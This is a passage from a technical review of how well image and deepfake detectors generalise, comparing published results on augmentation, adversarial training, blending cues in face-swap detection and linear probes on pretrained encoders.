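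Each network trained on one distortion beat human observers on that distortion, but on other distortions it often did no better than a network trained on undistorted pictures, and sometimes did worse. The clearest failure was between uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The two look similar to people, but a network trained on either one performed close to chance on the other.

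The team also trained networks on eight conditions at once, leaving out one of the two noises. These networks became accurate on every condition they were trained on, but reached only 11% to 14% accuracy on the missing noise, while a network trained specifically on that noise scored above 70%. Training on varied conditions was not enough to protect against the missing noise, even when the training data included a noise that people find similar.

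In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) studied when augmentation protects against other corruptions. They trained networks on all 512 possible combinations of nine simple image edits, five geometric and four affecting colour. They then tested each network on 15 corruptions, such as blur, noise and artificial fog.

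To measure similarity, they ran images through a separate network before and after an edit $t$ and recorded the average change in its features, $f(t)$. The distance from an augmentation scheme to a corruption $C$ is

$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}[f(c)]\big\rVert,$$

where $A$ is a large sample of edits from the scheme and $c$ is one random instance of the corruption. Only the closest edit counts. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and the error rate was above 0.6, so networks usually made fewer errors when some edit in their training data came close to the corruption. Brightness was an exception.

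An augmentation can help with a corruption it doesn't contain, as happened with motion blur. None of the nine edits was a blur, but the training program sometimes overlaid shifted copies of a picture, which looks like motion blur. Networks trained with geometric edits did much better on motion blur than a network trained without them, while colour edits did not help.

Training on a perturbation similar to the test one can also help when few training images contain it. When Mintun and colleagues mixed motion blur with impulse noise in training, error on impulse noise rose only when almost none of the training images contained it. This favours broad augmentation, since adding many irrelevant perturbations does little harm as long as a relevant one is among them.

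They then built a new benchmark from ten corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C, the standard one. They matched the two benchmarks in difficulty so that a network with ordinary training made about the same number of errors on both. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Augmentation | Standard corruptions | Dissimilar corruptions | Gain over ordinary training, standard | Gain, dissimilar |
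|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

AugMix, which overlays copies of an image altered in different ways, and Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square regions, looked equally good on the standard benchmark. Outside that benchmark, AugMix kept more than half of its gain, while Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of its gain. Averages also hide differences between corruptions. DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error by 31 points on one kind of noise, but by little more than two on a corruption called inverse sparkles.

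Five networks that didn't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop. One of them, pretrained on a huge collection of web photographs labelled by hashtag, had error rates of 38.1% and 39.2% on the two benchmarks. This is an early hint that broad pretraining helps, but the network was also much larger than the ResNet-50 in the table, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pretraining data.

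The perturbations in all these experiments leave the label unchanged, so the results apply most directly to nuisance augmentation, such as when a detector trained on JPEG compression is used on video compressed with a different codec. By analogy, a pseudo-fake used to simulate an attack would help if its traces were close to those of the real attack, but none of these studies tested this on forgeries.

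More recent evidence suggests that some augmentations can make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, compared 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on the same pictures in different ways. On each network, they tested 21 methods for detecting inputs unlike the training data. Detection tended to improve with the network's accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard network, and declined slightly as accuracy rose further.

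The paper links the decline partly to MixUp and CutMix, which combine two training images and their labels. They squeeze the network's features together, so familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap more. The unfamiliar inputs were mostly new kinds of object, and the correlation beyond the standard network's accuracy was very weak (−0.08), so the result is only a reason to test such augmentations in an attack detector before adopting them.

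### Adversarial training and unforeseen attacks

Adversarial training needs a limit on how much the attacker may change an image. The most common limit, $L_\infty$, caps the change to any single pixel. Another, $L_2$, caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a few pixels can change a lot if the others hardly change.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) introduced the ImageNet-UA benchmark in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* to find out how far this protection extends. They trained 48 networks on photographs from 100 categories, each network against one of eight attacks. The benchmark tests networks trained against $L_\infty$ or $L_2$ changes on six other attacks, including elastic warping and adversarially chosen fog and snow.

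For each attack, the benchmark computes a score by dividing the network's accuracy by the best accuracy that networks trained against that same attack achieved, over six attack strengths, and multiplying by 100. A score of 50 means the network reached half that best accuracy. The table shows networks trained against $L_\infty$ changes of increasing size, on a pixel scale from 0 to 255.

| Largest change per pixel in training | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Score against $L_\infty$ | Mean score on six unforeseen attacks |
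|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Some protection carries over, since training with $L_\infty$ changes of up to 4 tripled the score on unforeseen attacks. Raising the limit further improved the defence against $L_\infty$ for a while but weakened the network against the six other attacks. A developer who tested only against $L_\infty$ would have chosen 16 over 4 and ended up with a network that was worse against those attacks and less accurate on clean images. Training against $L_2$ did better, with a best mean score of 50.7.

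Kang and colleagues also warn against testing only mild attacks. A network trained against $L_2$ changes seemed well protected against slight elastic warping, but the protection disappeared when the warping was stronger.

Adding the second perturbation to the training data can weaken protection against the first. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of defending against perturbations within both limits on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of a ResNet-18 network under a standard suite of attacks.

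| Training | Under $L_\infty$ attacks | Under $L_2$ attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 44.4 | 57.0 |
| Both limits, with averaged losses | 39.5 | 61.3 |
| One network per limit, with weights merged repeatedly | 46.2 | 65.1 |

Averaging the losses gained four points against $L_2$ and lost five against $L_\infty$. The paper's own method, in the last row, trains two networks separately and regularly averages their weights into a third, from which both then continue training. It improved both results, so the drop in the second row is avoidable. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, the method's advantage over standard adversarial training shrank to between one and two points.

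The paper also reports a "union" score, but this is the average of the two accuracies, not the share of images classified correctly under both attacks. In the last row of the table, training included both perturbations, and the results don't measure robustness to a third.

### Unseen adversarial patches

An adversarial patch is a pattern that an attacker can print and stick onto an object to mislead an image classifier. Unlike the perturbations above, it is plainly visible, so a detector can look for it. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) tested how well detectors trained on one patch recognise others.

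The experiment used ten different patches, placed on photographs from ImageNet and COCO, two standard collections. Each detector was a simple classifier trained on an existing network's features from clean photographs and photographs with one patch. When the test used the same patch, the best classifier reached 99% accuracy on both collections with features from VGG16, an older convolutional network.

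With the other nine patches, the order of the encoders reversed. A vision transformer, a network that divides the image into small squares and relates each square to all the others, did best. With a linear classifier, it averaged 79.9% on COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet, compared with about 71% and 69% for the same type of classifier on VGG16 features. Random noise in the test images lowered the transformer's averages by another five or six points. Both detectors reuse an existing encoder, so the gap between them reflects the choice of encoder, not the benefit of pretraining over training from scratch.

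Kumar and Agarwal then added augmentation to their best configuration. They write accuracies such as "0.86%" in the text, but their tables use a scale from 0 to 1, so this figure means 86%.

| Augmentation in training | Unseen patches (%) | Unseen patches with unseen noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 80 |
| RandAugment | 86 | 78 |
| Cutout | 83 | 81 |
| Strong colour and geometric changes | 86 | 81 |

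RandAugment, which applies random edits from a fixed list, and Cutout, which blanks out part of the image, each changed accuracy by at most two points. The choice of training patch mattered far more. On COCO, average accuracy on unseen patches ranged from 73% to 86%, depending on which single patch the detector had trained on. This fits the two-cue example, since general edits vary the photographs without adding the features of other patches, and some patches share more features with the rest than others do.

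The paper also concludes that adding random noise during training doesn't help, because performance "decreases from 85.26% to 79.81%". But those figures round to the 85% and 80% in the first row of the table, which gives the results without any augmentation. The drop may therefore come from adding noise during testing, so the effect of training with noise remains unclear.

### Adversarial perturbations and pretrained encoders

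In the same study, patches reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier, from 82.7% to 60.9%, but reduced a vision transformer's accuracy only from 85.1% to 82.7%. However, the patches had been designed in earlier work to attack three older convolutional networks, so the result is little evidence that the transformer would resist patches designed to attack it.

Khan and Krawczyk (2025) examined that harder case in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, using a small version of DINOv2. Their detector looks for defects in industrial products by comparing the features of each small region of a photograph with those from four pictures of flawless items. It treats any region with no close match as suspicious. The encoder stays frozen throughout.

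In the test, the attacker knows the whole system and can change each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255. The table gives AUROC in per cent on three collections of product photographs.

| Dataset | Clean images | Perturbed, no defence | Perturbed, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 97.5 | 25.8 | 76.2 |
| VisA | 91.2 | 24.9 | 61.8 |
| MPDD | 78.7 | 32.1 | 59.4 |

Without a defence, all three results fall far below 50%, so the detector usually ranked flawless products as more suspicious than defective ones. Pretraining gave no useful protection. The experiment covers only one small encoder on industrial photographs and includes no forgeries, but it is enough to show that broad pretraining does not make an encoder robust by itself. Pretraining gives the encoder more varied data, but it doesn't search for the worst case as adversarial training does.

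The defence leaves the encoder unchanged. It scores several slightly shifted copies of the image and takes the median, which removes some of the perturbation's effect. A small added network then moves the features back towards those of clean images. That network is trained on noisy and adversarially perturbed copies of the four reference images, so the protection comes partly from data augmentation. When the attacker also accounted for the defence, the AUROC on MVTec-AD fell further, to 67.1%.

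Khan and Krawczyk compared their defended DINOv2 detector with PatchGuard, an earlier detector whose developers trained the whole encoder on adversarial examples. PatchGuard had the full set of normal training images, not just four. Under perturbation, it did better than the DINOv2 detector on VisA (75.8%) and MPDD (70.6%), but on MVTec-AD it reached 68.3%, about eight points lower.

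## Detectors that look for blending, and faces that were never blended

A pretrained encoder may have features that help detect many kinds of forgery, but the labelled fakes it is fine-tuned on determine which of those features the detector uses. For face forgeries, those fakes usually come from FaceForensics++, whose four tools all blend an altered face into a real frame. In *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis*, published in May 2026, Yermakov and colleagues argue that the leading detectors succeed mainly by finding traces of this blending.

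Alpha blending mixes two pictures pixel by pixel according to a mask. Shiohara and Yamasaki use it to make self-blended images. The detectors might succeed for reasons other than detecting blending. They might pick up marks that a generator leaves in the face it generates, or respond to something implausible in the scene, such as light falling on the face from the wrong side.

The hypothesis covers detectors that judge one frame at a time and were trained on datasets of blended fakes. It would explain why replacing the FaceForensics++ forgeries with self-blended images hardly changed a detector's results on other datasets, since both would mainly teach a network to find seams.

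Yermakov and colleagues tested four detectors built on pretrained encoders and trained on FaceForensics++. GenD-PE, their own earlier detector, uses Meta's Perception Encoder and fine-tunes only its normalisation layers, a tiny share of the weights. Effort and ForAda adapt CLIP in two other ways, and FS-VFM uses an encoder pretrained on faces. If the hypothesis is right, these detectors rely on much the same cue as a network trained on self-blended images, despite their far broader pretraining.

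### Seams without a forgery tool

For the first test, the team took nine deepfake datasets and replaced every fake with self-blended images made from the real videos. No generator was used to make these images, and none of the detectors had trained on similar ones. A detector that relied only on marks left by generators should have scored about 50%. GenD-PE averaged 97.6%, ForAda 97.4% and FS-VFM 90.6%.

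Blending a real face is therefore enough to raise the scores. Yermakov and colleagues go further and call the features learned from FaceForensics++ functionally identical to the boundaries in self-blended images. The test can't establish that, because the detectors may also respond to cues that these images don't contain. The images' altered colour and sharpness may also contribute to the higher scores, along with the seam.

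The team repeated the test with two gentler ways of combining pictures. Poisson blending adjusts the pasted region so that its colours blend smoothly into the surroundings. Laplacian blending mixes coarse and fine detail separately, with a wider transition for the coarse detail. GenD-PE scored 97.7% on the Poisson images and 95.1% on the Laplacian ones, and Effort scored 95.9% and 90.8%. So the detectors also respond to kinds of blending other than the plain mixing the hypothesis is named after.

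### Labelling seams as real

The second test measured what happens when seams stop being a reliable sign of forgery. The team fine-tuned the Perception Encoder on 720 real videos and 2,880 forgeries from FaceForensics++. They then repeated the training twice with 720 self-blended images added, labelling them "fake" in one run as attack simulation and "real" in the other as nuisance augmentation.

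The table gives the mean AUROC in per cent over 15 datasets, one of which is the test portion of FaceForensics++.

| Added images | Alpha blending | Poisson blending | Laplacian blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| Labelled "fake" | 91.1 | 89.7 | 89.3 |
| Labelled "real" | 82.8 | 88.2 | 87.3 |

Labelling alpha-blended images "real" lowered the score on all 15 datasets, by 1.3 points (DFDC) to 13.3 points (DeepSpeak v2). On FaceForensics++ itself, the score fell only from 96.6% to 94.7%. The network evidently learned other ways to recognise the tools it had trained on, but these worked less well on other datasets. CLIP and DINOv3 encoders showed the same pattern during validation.

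The remaining 82.8% is far above chance, so self-blended images don't contain every useful cue. The other cues may include marks left by generators and traces of blending that self-blended images reproduce poorly.

The drop of 6.5 points shows that seams contribute to performance on other datasets, but it doesn't measure what share of the original detector's decisions depended on them. A network can rely almost entirely on an easy cue and still learn another when its training data makes the easy one useless.

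The Poisson and Laplacian results are harder to interpret. Labelling those images "real" lowered the mean by only one or two points, and scores on individual datasets moved in both directions. The score on Celeb-DF-v2 rose from 87.5% to 91.0% with Poisson images, while the score on FaceShifter fell from 89.4% to 75.0% with Laplacian images. The network may have learned not to flag these gentler transitions while still flagging ordinary alpha-blended seams as forgery. That would fit the hypothesis, but the team didn't test this explanation.

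### Hard and soft edges

In the third test, a program cut the face out of each of 178 real videos from Celeb-DF-v2, brightened it and put it back. The increase in brightness ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of 10%. The real class included videos brightened as a whole by the same amount, so brightness alone couldn't separate the classes.

The program put the face back with either a sharp edge or a soft one, made by blurring the mask with a Gaussian filter of width 7. With a sharp edge, GenD-PE scored above 96% when the face was only 10% brighter. With a soft edge, the face had to be about 60% brighter for a similar score. Effort and ForAda scored about 80% and 78% with a sharp edge when the face was 10% brighter, and about 98% when it was 20% brighter. With a soft edge, they passed 85% only when the face was 40% to 60% brighter.

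Some arithmetic shows how much the blur hides. Suppose the skin has a brightness of 120 on a scale of 0 to 255. Making the face 10% brighter raises it to 132, so a sharp edge produces a jump of 12 levels between neighbouring pixels. If the filter width is in pixels, the steepest change across the blurred edge is

$$\frac{12}{7\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 0.7$$

levels per pixel. At a 60% increase, it is about 4 levels per pixel, still only a third of the original jump. GenD-PE nevertheless did about equally well in the two cases, so it probably also responds to the general contrast between a bright face and darker surroundings.

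The sharp edge is unusually easy to detect. Forgers normally soften the edge of a pasted face, and the videos in this test had no added compression to hide it. The soft-edge results are a better guide to how these detectors respond to careful edits.

### False alarms on edited photographs

Brightening a face in a photo editor doesn't make the picture a deepfake, so a detector meant to find AI forgeries raises a false alarm if it flags that picture. The third test shows that such edits can raise the scores of real videos, but it doesn't measure how many would be flagged in use. Even with an AUROC of 98%, the edited videos could all score below the operator's threshold.

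*Deceptive Beauty* (2025) tested how beauty filters, a common edit of this kind, affect deepfake detection. AlexNet, an older convolutional network, performed worse when the filter was applied to real images and better when it was applied to fakes. A second detector showed the opposite pattern. A filter can therefore make a real face look forged to one detector and help a deepfake get past another. This experiment doesn't isolate blending, because a beauty filter changes much more than the edge of a face.

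Adding edited photographs to the training data and labelling them "real" might train a detector to ignore harmless blending, but it could also make the detector miss more face swaps. In the second test, a similar change using self-blended images reduced detection on every dataset. A narrower selection of edits might reduce it less.

### Results by type of generator

If detectors depend on blending, they should do worse on fakes made without it. Yermakov and colleagues compared results by generator on two recent datasets. One is RedFace, which Shi, Li and colleagues built with commercial online services and described in *Towards Real-World Deepfake Detection* (2025). Its entirely synthetic faces were generated from text prompts, while its real images are celebrity photographs selected from CelebA.

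The other dataset is DeepSpeak v2. In *The DeepSpeak Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) distinguish fakes that alter an existing video, such as face swaps and lip-syncs, from avatars, which animate a single still image. The real videos are webcam recordings that paid participants made of themselves.

The table gives AUROC in per cent. BlenD is a detector that Yermakov and colleagues trained only on real images and self-blended copies. The last three rows are for avatar generators.

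| Fakes | Pastes a face into a real frame | GenD-PE | Effort | FS-VFM | BlenD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedFace, face swaps | Yes | 99.6 | 90.8 | 86.0 | 87.0 |
| RedFace, entire face synthesis | No | 23.9 | 29.7 | 67.6 | 71.5 |
| DeepSpeak v2, Diff2Lip | Yes | 94.1 | 79.1 | 93.9 | 98.0 |
| DeepSpeak v2, FaceFusion | Yes | 94.6 | 83.6 | 82.3 | 88.3 |
| DeepSpeak v2, LatentSync | Yes | 83.1 | 55.1 | 84.8 | 88.4 |
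| DeepSpeak v2, HelloMeme | No | 79.1 | 65.0 | 73.8 | 66.2 |
| DeepSpeak v2, MEMO | No | 68.8 | 58.1 | 79.7 | 62.3 |
| DeepSpeak v2, LivePortrait | No | 64.4 | 52.3 | 70.7 | 55.0 |

BlenD scored 98.0% on Diff2Lip and 62.3% on MEMO. Both use diffusion models, so the type of generator alone can't explain the difference. Diff2Lip redraws the mouth in an existing video and pastes the result back, while MEMO produces a talking head from one photograph. Yermakov and colleagues attribute the high score to visible seams in Diff2Lip's output. The two also differ in how the head moves and how much of the picture is new, which may also contribute to the gap.

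The pattern has exceptions. Effort scored only 55.1% on LatentSync, which pastes its output back, and 65.0% on HelloMeme, which doesn't. Pasting can evidently leave traces that some detectors miss.

LivePortrait is also an uncertain example of a generator without blending. According to Analytics India Magazine, it can stitch an animated face back into the original picture, so whether its output is blended depends on the settings. In the team's TwinD benchmark, GenD-PE scored about 90% on LivePortrait videos from another dataset, compared with 64.4% here. The score must therefore depend on the choice of real videos, the settings and the processing as well as the generator.

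An ablation by Yermakov and colleagues gives more direct evidence. They trained the Perception Encoder only on FaceForensics++, and it averaged 96.6% on ten datasets of blending fakes but 70.9% on five datasets of entire face synthesis. These averages cover many generators, so they depend less on the settings of any one tool than the LivePortrait scores do.

### What a score below chance means

GenD-PE's 23.9% on RedFace is worse than random guessing. The detector distinguishes the synthesised faces from the real photographs, but usually gives the real ones higher scores.

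Reversing the scores would turn 23.9% into 76.1%, but it would also turn the 99.6% on face swaps from the same dataset into 0.4%. An operator who doesn't know which kind of fake to expect can't decide in advance whether to reverse them.

The two-cue example, in which real and fully generated images both had an average seam score of 0, shows how this can happen. Suppose that generated images average −1 instead, because a single process produces the whole picture and leaves fewer mismatches than real photographs contain. If the spread stays the same, the result is

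$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{-1}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\approx 24\%,$$

almost exactly GenD-PE's score. But the AUROC would also be 24% if generated images stayed at 0 and the real photographs averaged 1, perhaps because of retouching or compression. With a threshold of 1, the detector would miss 98% of the fakes in the first case and raise false alarms on 16% of the real images. In the second case, it would miss 84% and raise false alarms on 50%. As Yermakov and colleagues point out, a wrongly ordered pair doesn't reveal whether the real sample scored too high or the fake too low.

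Shi and colleagues found an even lower score with UnivFD, which trains a classifier on frozen CLIP features. After training on FaceForensics++, it scored 99.2% on that dataset and 80.9% on RedFace's face swaps, but only 10.8% on RedFace's entirely synthesised faces. Xception, trained on the same dataset without CLIP, scored 50.2% on the synthesised faces. The CLIP features separated those faces from the real photographs, but training on FaceForensics++ made the classifier use the features in the wrong direction.

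When Shi and colleagues trained UnivFD on synthesised faces from RedFace, it scored above 99% on other faces from the same collection, even after compression or blurring. The encoder clearly provided usable information. However, the real photographs came from CelebA and the fakes from online services, so some of that information may reflect where the files came from rather than how the faces were made.

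*Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement* (2026) tested B-Free, a detector trained to find images that have passed through a diffusion model. The paper compared photographs in which one object had been added or removed with unedited copies of the same photographs that had passed through the diffusion model's autoencoder, which compresses a picture and rebuilds it. B-Free scored an AUROC of 11.3%. It usually rated the unedited copies as more likely to be generated because it responded to the autoencoder's traces rather than to the edit.

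### Evidence that blending doesn't explain

BlenD's results count against a simple explanation for GenD-PE's 23.9%, that a detector trained to find seams is especially likely to classify a picture without them as real. BlenD uses the same encoder as GenD-PE and trained on no fakes except self-blended images, so if that explanation were right, it should show the problem most clearly. Instead, it scored 71.5% on RedFace's entire face synthesis, the best of the six detectors compared there.

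BlenD's real training images came from 50 varied sources, while GenD-PE's came from FaceForensics++ alone. GenD-PE may have learned too narrow a range of real faces and therefore scored the CelebA photographs too high. The two detectors also trained on different fakes, so this comparison can't show whether the narrower set of real images caused the high scores.

The results on face reenactment are mixed too. On the Celeb-DF++ dataset, GenD-PE scored 90.8% and BlenD 66.2%, so GenD-PE probably learned something from the forgeries in FaceForensics++ that it couldn't have learned from self-blended images. On RedFace's reenactments, BlenD did better, scoring 80.3% to GenD-PE's 59.6%.

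Detectors trained on FaceForensics++ can differ in how sensitive they are to blending. FS-VFM's score in the brightness test, for example, levelled off near 75% whether the edge was sharp or soft. It also had the lowest average on self-blended images, but at 90.6% it still responded strongly to them. Lower sensitivity to blending doesn't guarantee better results on faces made without it. FS-VFM beat GenD-PE by more than 40 points on RedFace's entire face synthesis, but averaged 65.7% on the five such datasets in the TwinD benchmark, compared with 78.1% for GenD-PE.

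## How pretrained models detect generated images, and which fakes they miss

A fully generated image has no pasted region, so a detector needs a cue other than a seam. Pretrained encoders can supply one, as Shi and colleagues showed when they trained UnivFD on synthesised faces. Recognising images from other generators after training on one is harder, and success depends on the encoder and how much of it the developer retrains.

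### From a text prompt to full fine-tuning

The lightest method trains nothing. CLIP and similar models include a second network that turns text into features, so a program can compare a picture with phrases such as "a photograph" and "an AI-generated image". This is a *zero-shot prompt*. If $h$ is the picture's feature vector and $t_k$ the vector of phrase $k$, the program picks the phrase with the highest cosine similarity:

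$$s_k=\frac{h\cdot t_k}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert t_k\rVert}.$$

This works only if pretraining has linked the look of generated images to words for them.

A linear probe uses labelled examples instead of words. It computes

$$z = w\cdot h + b$$

and calls the picture generated if $z$ is above zero. Training sets only $w$ and $b$, so the probe depends on a difference that already exists along some direction in the features.

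*Normalisation tuning* changes the features slightly. An encoder of the transformer type is a stack of blocks, and each block contains normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)_i=\gamma_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{s}+\beta_i.$$

Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the values in $x$. The developer trains only $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which can strengthen or weaken individual values. The large matrices that combine the values stay fixed.

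GenD, the face forgery detector by Yermakov and colleagues, works this way and trains about 0.03% of its encoder's 304 million weights. It also scales the final feature vector to length 1 and adds two terms to the usual classification loss. In the version built on CLIP, the total is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+0.1\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{same class}}\lVert u-u'\rVert^2+0.5\,\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{any pair}}\,e^{-2\lVert u-u'\rVert^2},$$

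where $u$ and $u'$ are the scaled features of two samples. The first added term pulls samples of the same class together, and the second spreads all samples over the sphere. For a video, GenD averages its outputs over 32 frames.

LoRA does change the large matrices, but only in a restricted way. It replaces a frozen matrix $W_0$ with

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. For a square matrix of width $d$, $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns. With a rank $r$ of 8, the change can respond to only eight independent directions in the input.

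Take an encoder with 12 blocks and width 768, and apply LoRA to two matrices in each block. The number of trained weights is

$$2\times12\times8\times(768+768)=294{,}912.$$

The two small matrices together have 12,288 weights, one forty-eighth of the 589,824 in the matrix they modify. Full fine-tuning trains every weight. The table compares the methods on this encoder, assuming two normalisation layers per block and one at the end.

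| Method | Trained weights in the encoder | Trained weights in the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Linear probe | 0 | 769 |
| Normalisation tuning | 38,400 | 769 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 294,912 | 769 |
| Full fine-tuning | About 86 million | 769 |

### UnivFD and the unseen diffusion models

The work on UnivFD began with a case in which data augmentation failed. *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023) examined an earlier detector, a ResNet-50 trained on 360,000 photographs and 360,000 images from ProGAN, with blur and JPEG compression as nuisance augmentation. ProGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), the leading type of generator before diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise in steps.

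The detector caught 63% of the images from CycleGAN, another GAN, but only 3% to 5% of those from two diffusion models and DALL-E. It correctly classified about 99% of real photographs. GAN images contained a repeating pattern in their frequency spectrum that the diffusion images lacked, and Ojha and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to detect only that pattern and to classify any image without it as real.

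They then used the same ProGAN data with a frozen CLIP encoder. One version trained a linear probe. The other stored the features of all training images and gave each test image the label of its nearest neighbour. On unseen diffusion and autoregressive generators, accuracy rose by 23.4 points with the probe and 25.9 with the nearest neighbour. An encoder pretrained only on ImageNet didn't work, so freezing the features was not enough.

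### Newer encoders

UnivFD is no longer a strong detector. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) compared it with linear probes on newer encoders. They trained each probe without augmentation, using ImageNet photographs and images from one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over real and generated images. GenImage is a standard benchmark with images from eight generators, and Chameleon consists of images collected online. AIGIHolmes and AIGI-Now contain images from newer generators, including commercial ones. DDA is a specialised detector that uses DINOv2 and is trained on autoencoder reconstructions.

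| Detector | GenImage | Chameleon | AIGIHolmes | AIGI-Now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD (CLIP) | 81.7 | 60.2 | 78.4 | 53.1 |
| MetaCLIP probe (2023) | 76.6 | 64.4 | 89.6 | 89.2 |
| MetaCLIP 2 probe (2025) | 89.2 | 93.0 | 94.2 | 90.7 |
| SigLIP 2 probe (2025) | 94.5 | 85.9 | 97.3 | 84.3 |
| Perception Encoder probe (2025) | 93.8 | 95.9 | 97.8 | 89.1 |
| DINOv3 probe (2025) | 96.4 | 91.4 | 97.2 | 86.4 |
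| DDA | 89.0 | 82.4 | 96.3 | 69.5 |

The GenImage averages are inflated because they include Stable Diffusion 1.4 itself and its close relative 1.5. Chameleon separates the detectors more clearly. DDA was the only specialised detector in the comparison to exceed 63% there, and several others caught fewer than one fake in ten.

Zhou and colleagues also report an average over four collections of online images, but it may contain an error. For all eleven specialised detectors, the score on fakes from one collection (SocialRF) matches the average score on another (CommunityAI) to within a thousandth. This looks like a copying mistake, so the Chameleon results are safer to rely on.

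In *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026) also trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images without augmentation. Their version of the GenImage training data removes known biases, such as differences in file compression between real and generated images. Their real test photographs came from a separate dataset, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising ImageNet images.

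The next table gives AUROC in per cent. The first column of results shows the mean over the nine generators absent from training. Firefly is Adobe's commercial generator. PixelDiT works directly on pixels, without the autoencoder that Stable Diffusion uses.

| Encoder | Nine unseen generators | Firefly | PixelDiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 84.3 | 89.5 | 83.6 |
| MetaCLIP 2 | 96.6 | 92.9 | 96.8 |
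| DINOv3, base | 90.0 | 73.2 | 97.3 |
| DINOv3, large | 93.7 | 76.9 | 98.9 |
| DINOv3, 7 billion weights | 98.6 | 92.2 | 100.0 |
| DINOv3, 7 billion weights, with LoRA | 99.4 | 97.4 | 100.0 |

Encoder size affects detection. The three DINOv3 encoders share their web pretraining, yet the score on Firefly rises by 19 points from the smallest to the largest.

A broader comparison by Abdullah, Ebert and Wasenmüller (2026), *TAP into the Patch Tokens*, ranks the encoders differently. They tested six encoder families on OpenSDI, which mixes fully generated images with photographs in which a generator has redrawn one region. They trained linear probes on 100,000 real images and 100,000 from Stable Diffusion 1.5, using JPEG compression and blur as augmentation, and tested them on images from that generator and four others.

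The largest Perception Encoder averaged 89.8% accuracy. The best versions of SigLIP 2, DINOv3 and CLIP reached 86.7%, 83.1% and 77.5%, while SAM 2.1, a model built for outlining objects, reached 68.9%. Resolution accounts for part of such gaps. The same CLIP architecture scored 67.1% with images 224 pixels wide and 77.5% at 336. But the large DINOv3 encoder's accuracy on images from the generator Flux fell from 75.3% to 69.0% as the width grew from 256 to 1,024 pixels.

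Results can differ even for the same encoder. Zhou et al. and Abdullah et al. each trained a linear probe on the same size of Perception Encoder, with the same Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, and tested it on Chameleon. Both probes detected at least 94% of the fakes, but Zhou et al.'s probe correctly classified 97.0% of the real photographs, while Abdullah et al.'s correctly classified only 53.6%. Only Abdullah et al. used augmentation, but the learning rates and lengths of training also differed, so augmentation may not be the cause.

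### Exposure to generated images

Images from a supposedly new generator may be in the encoder's pretraining data, the detector's labelled training data, or both. The attack counts as unseen only if the labelled data contains none of these images.

Leakage through the labelled data is easy to overlook. *When Are Predictions Enough?* (2026) notes that many test images from the "held-out" generators of DF40, a benchmark of 40 forgery methods, also appear in its pooled training set. In *SSAFE*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a Perception Encoder probe on 10,000 selected images and report 96.4% on their own new benchmark. But both the benchmark and the pool they selected from draw on images collected for human preference ratings, so the training images may include some from the benchmark's generators.

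Zhou et al. and Cozzolino et al. largely avoid this problem by taking all their labelled fakes from one generator. Neither study can rule out that its encoders saw generated images during pretraining, and Zhou et al. think this probably explains the newer encoders' success. They point out that links to two sites for generated images became much more common from 2023 in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

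Zhou and colleagues first ran a test similar to a zero-shot prompt. They compared collections of generated images with a list of words and phrases to find the closest match. For Chameleon, the closest match was "AI generated" with both MetaCLIP models and the Perception Encoder, "modern design" with the original CLIP, and "genuine" with SigLIP 2. They attribute the CLIP and SigLIP 2 results to older pretraining data.

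The matches don't predict which encoder makes a good detector. SigLIP 2's linear probe reached 85.9% on Chameleon even though the model matched generated images to the wrong word. The 2023 MetaCLIP matched them to the right phrase, but its probe flagged 63% of Chameleon's real photographs as fake. The reported matches are for generated images, so they also don't show how often real photographs would match "AI generated".

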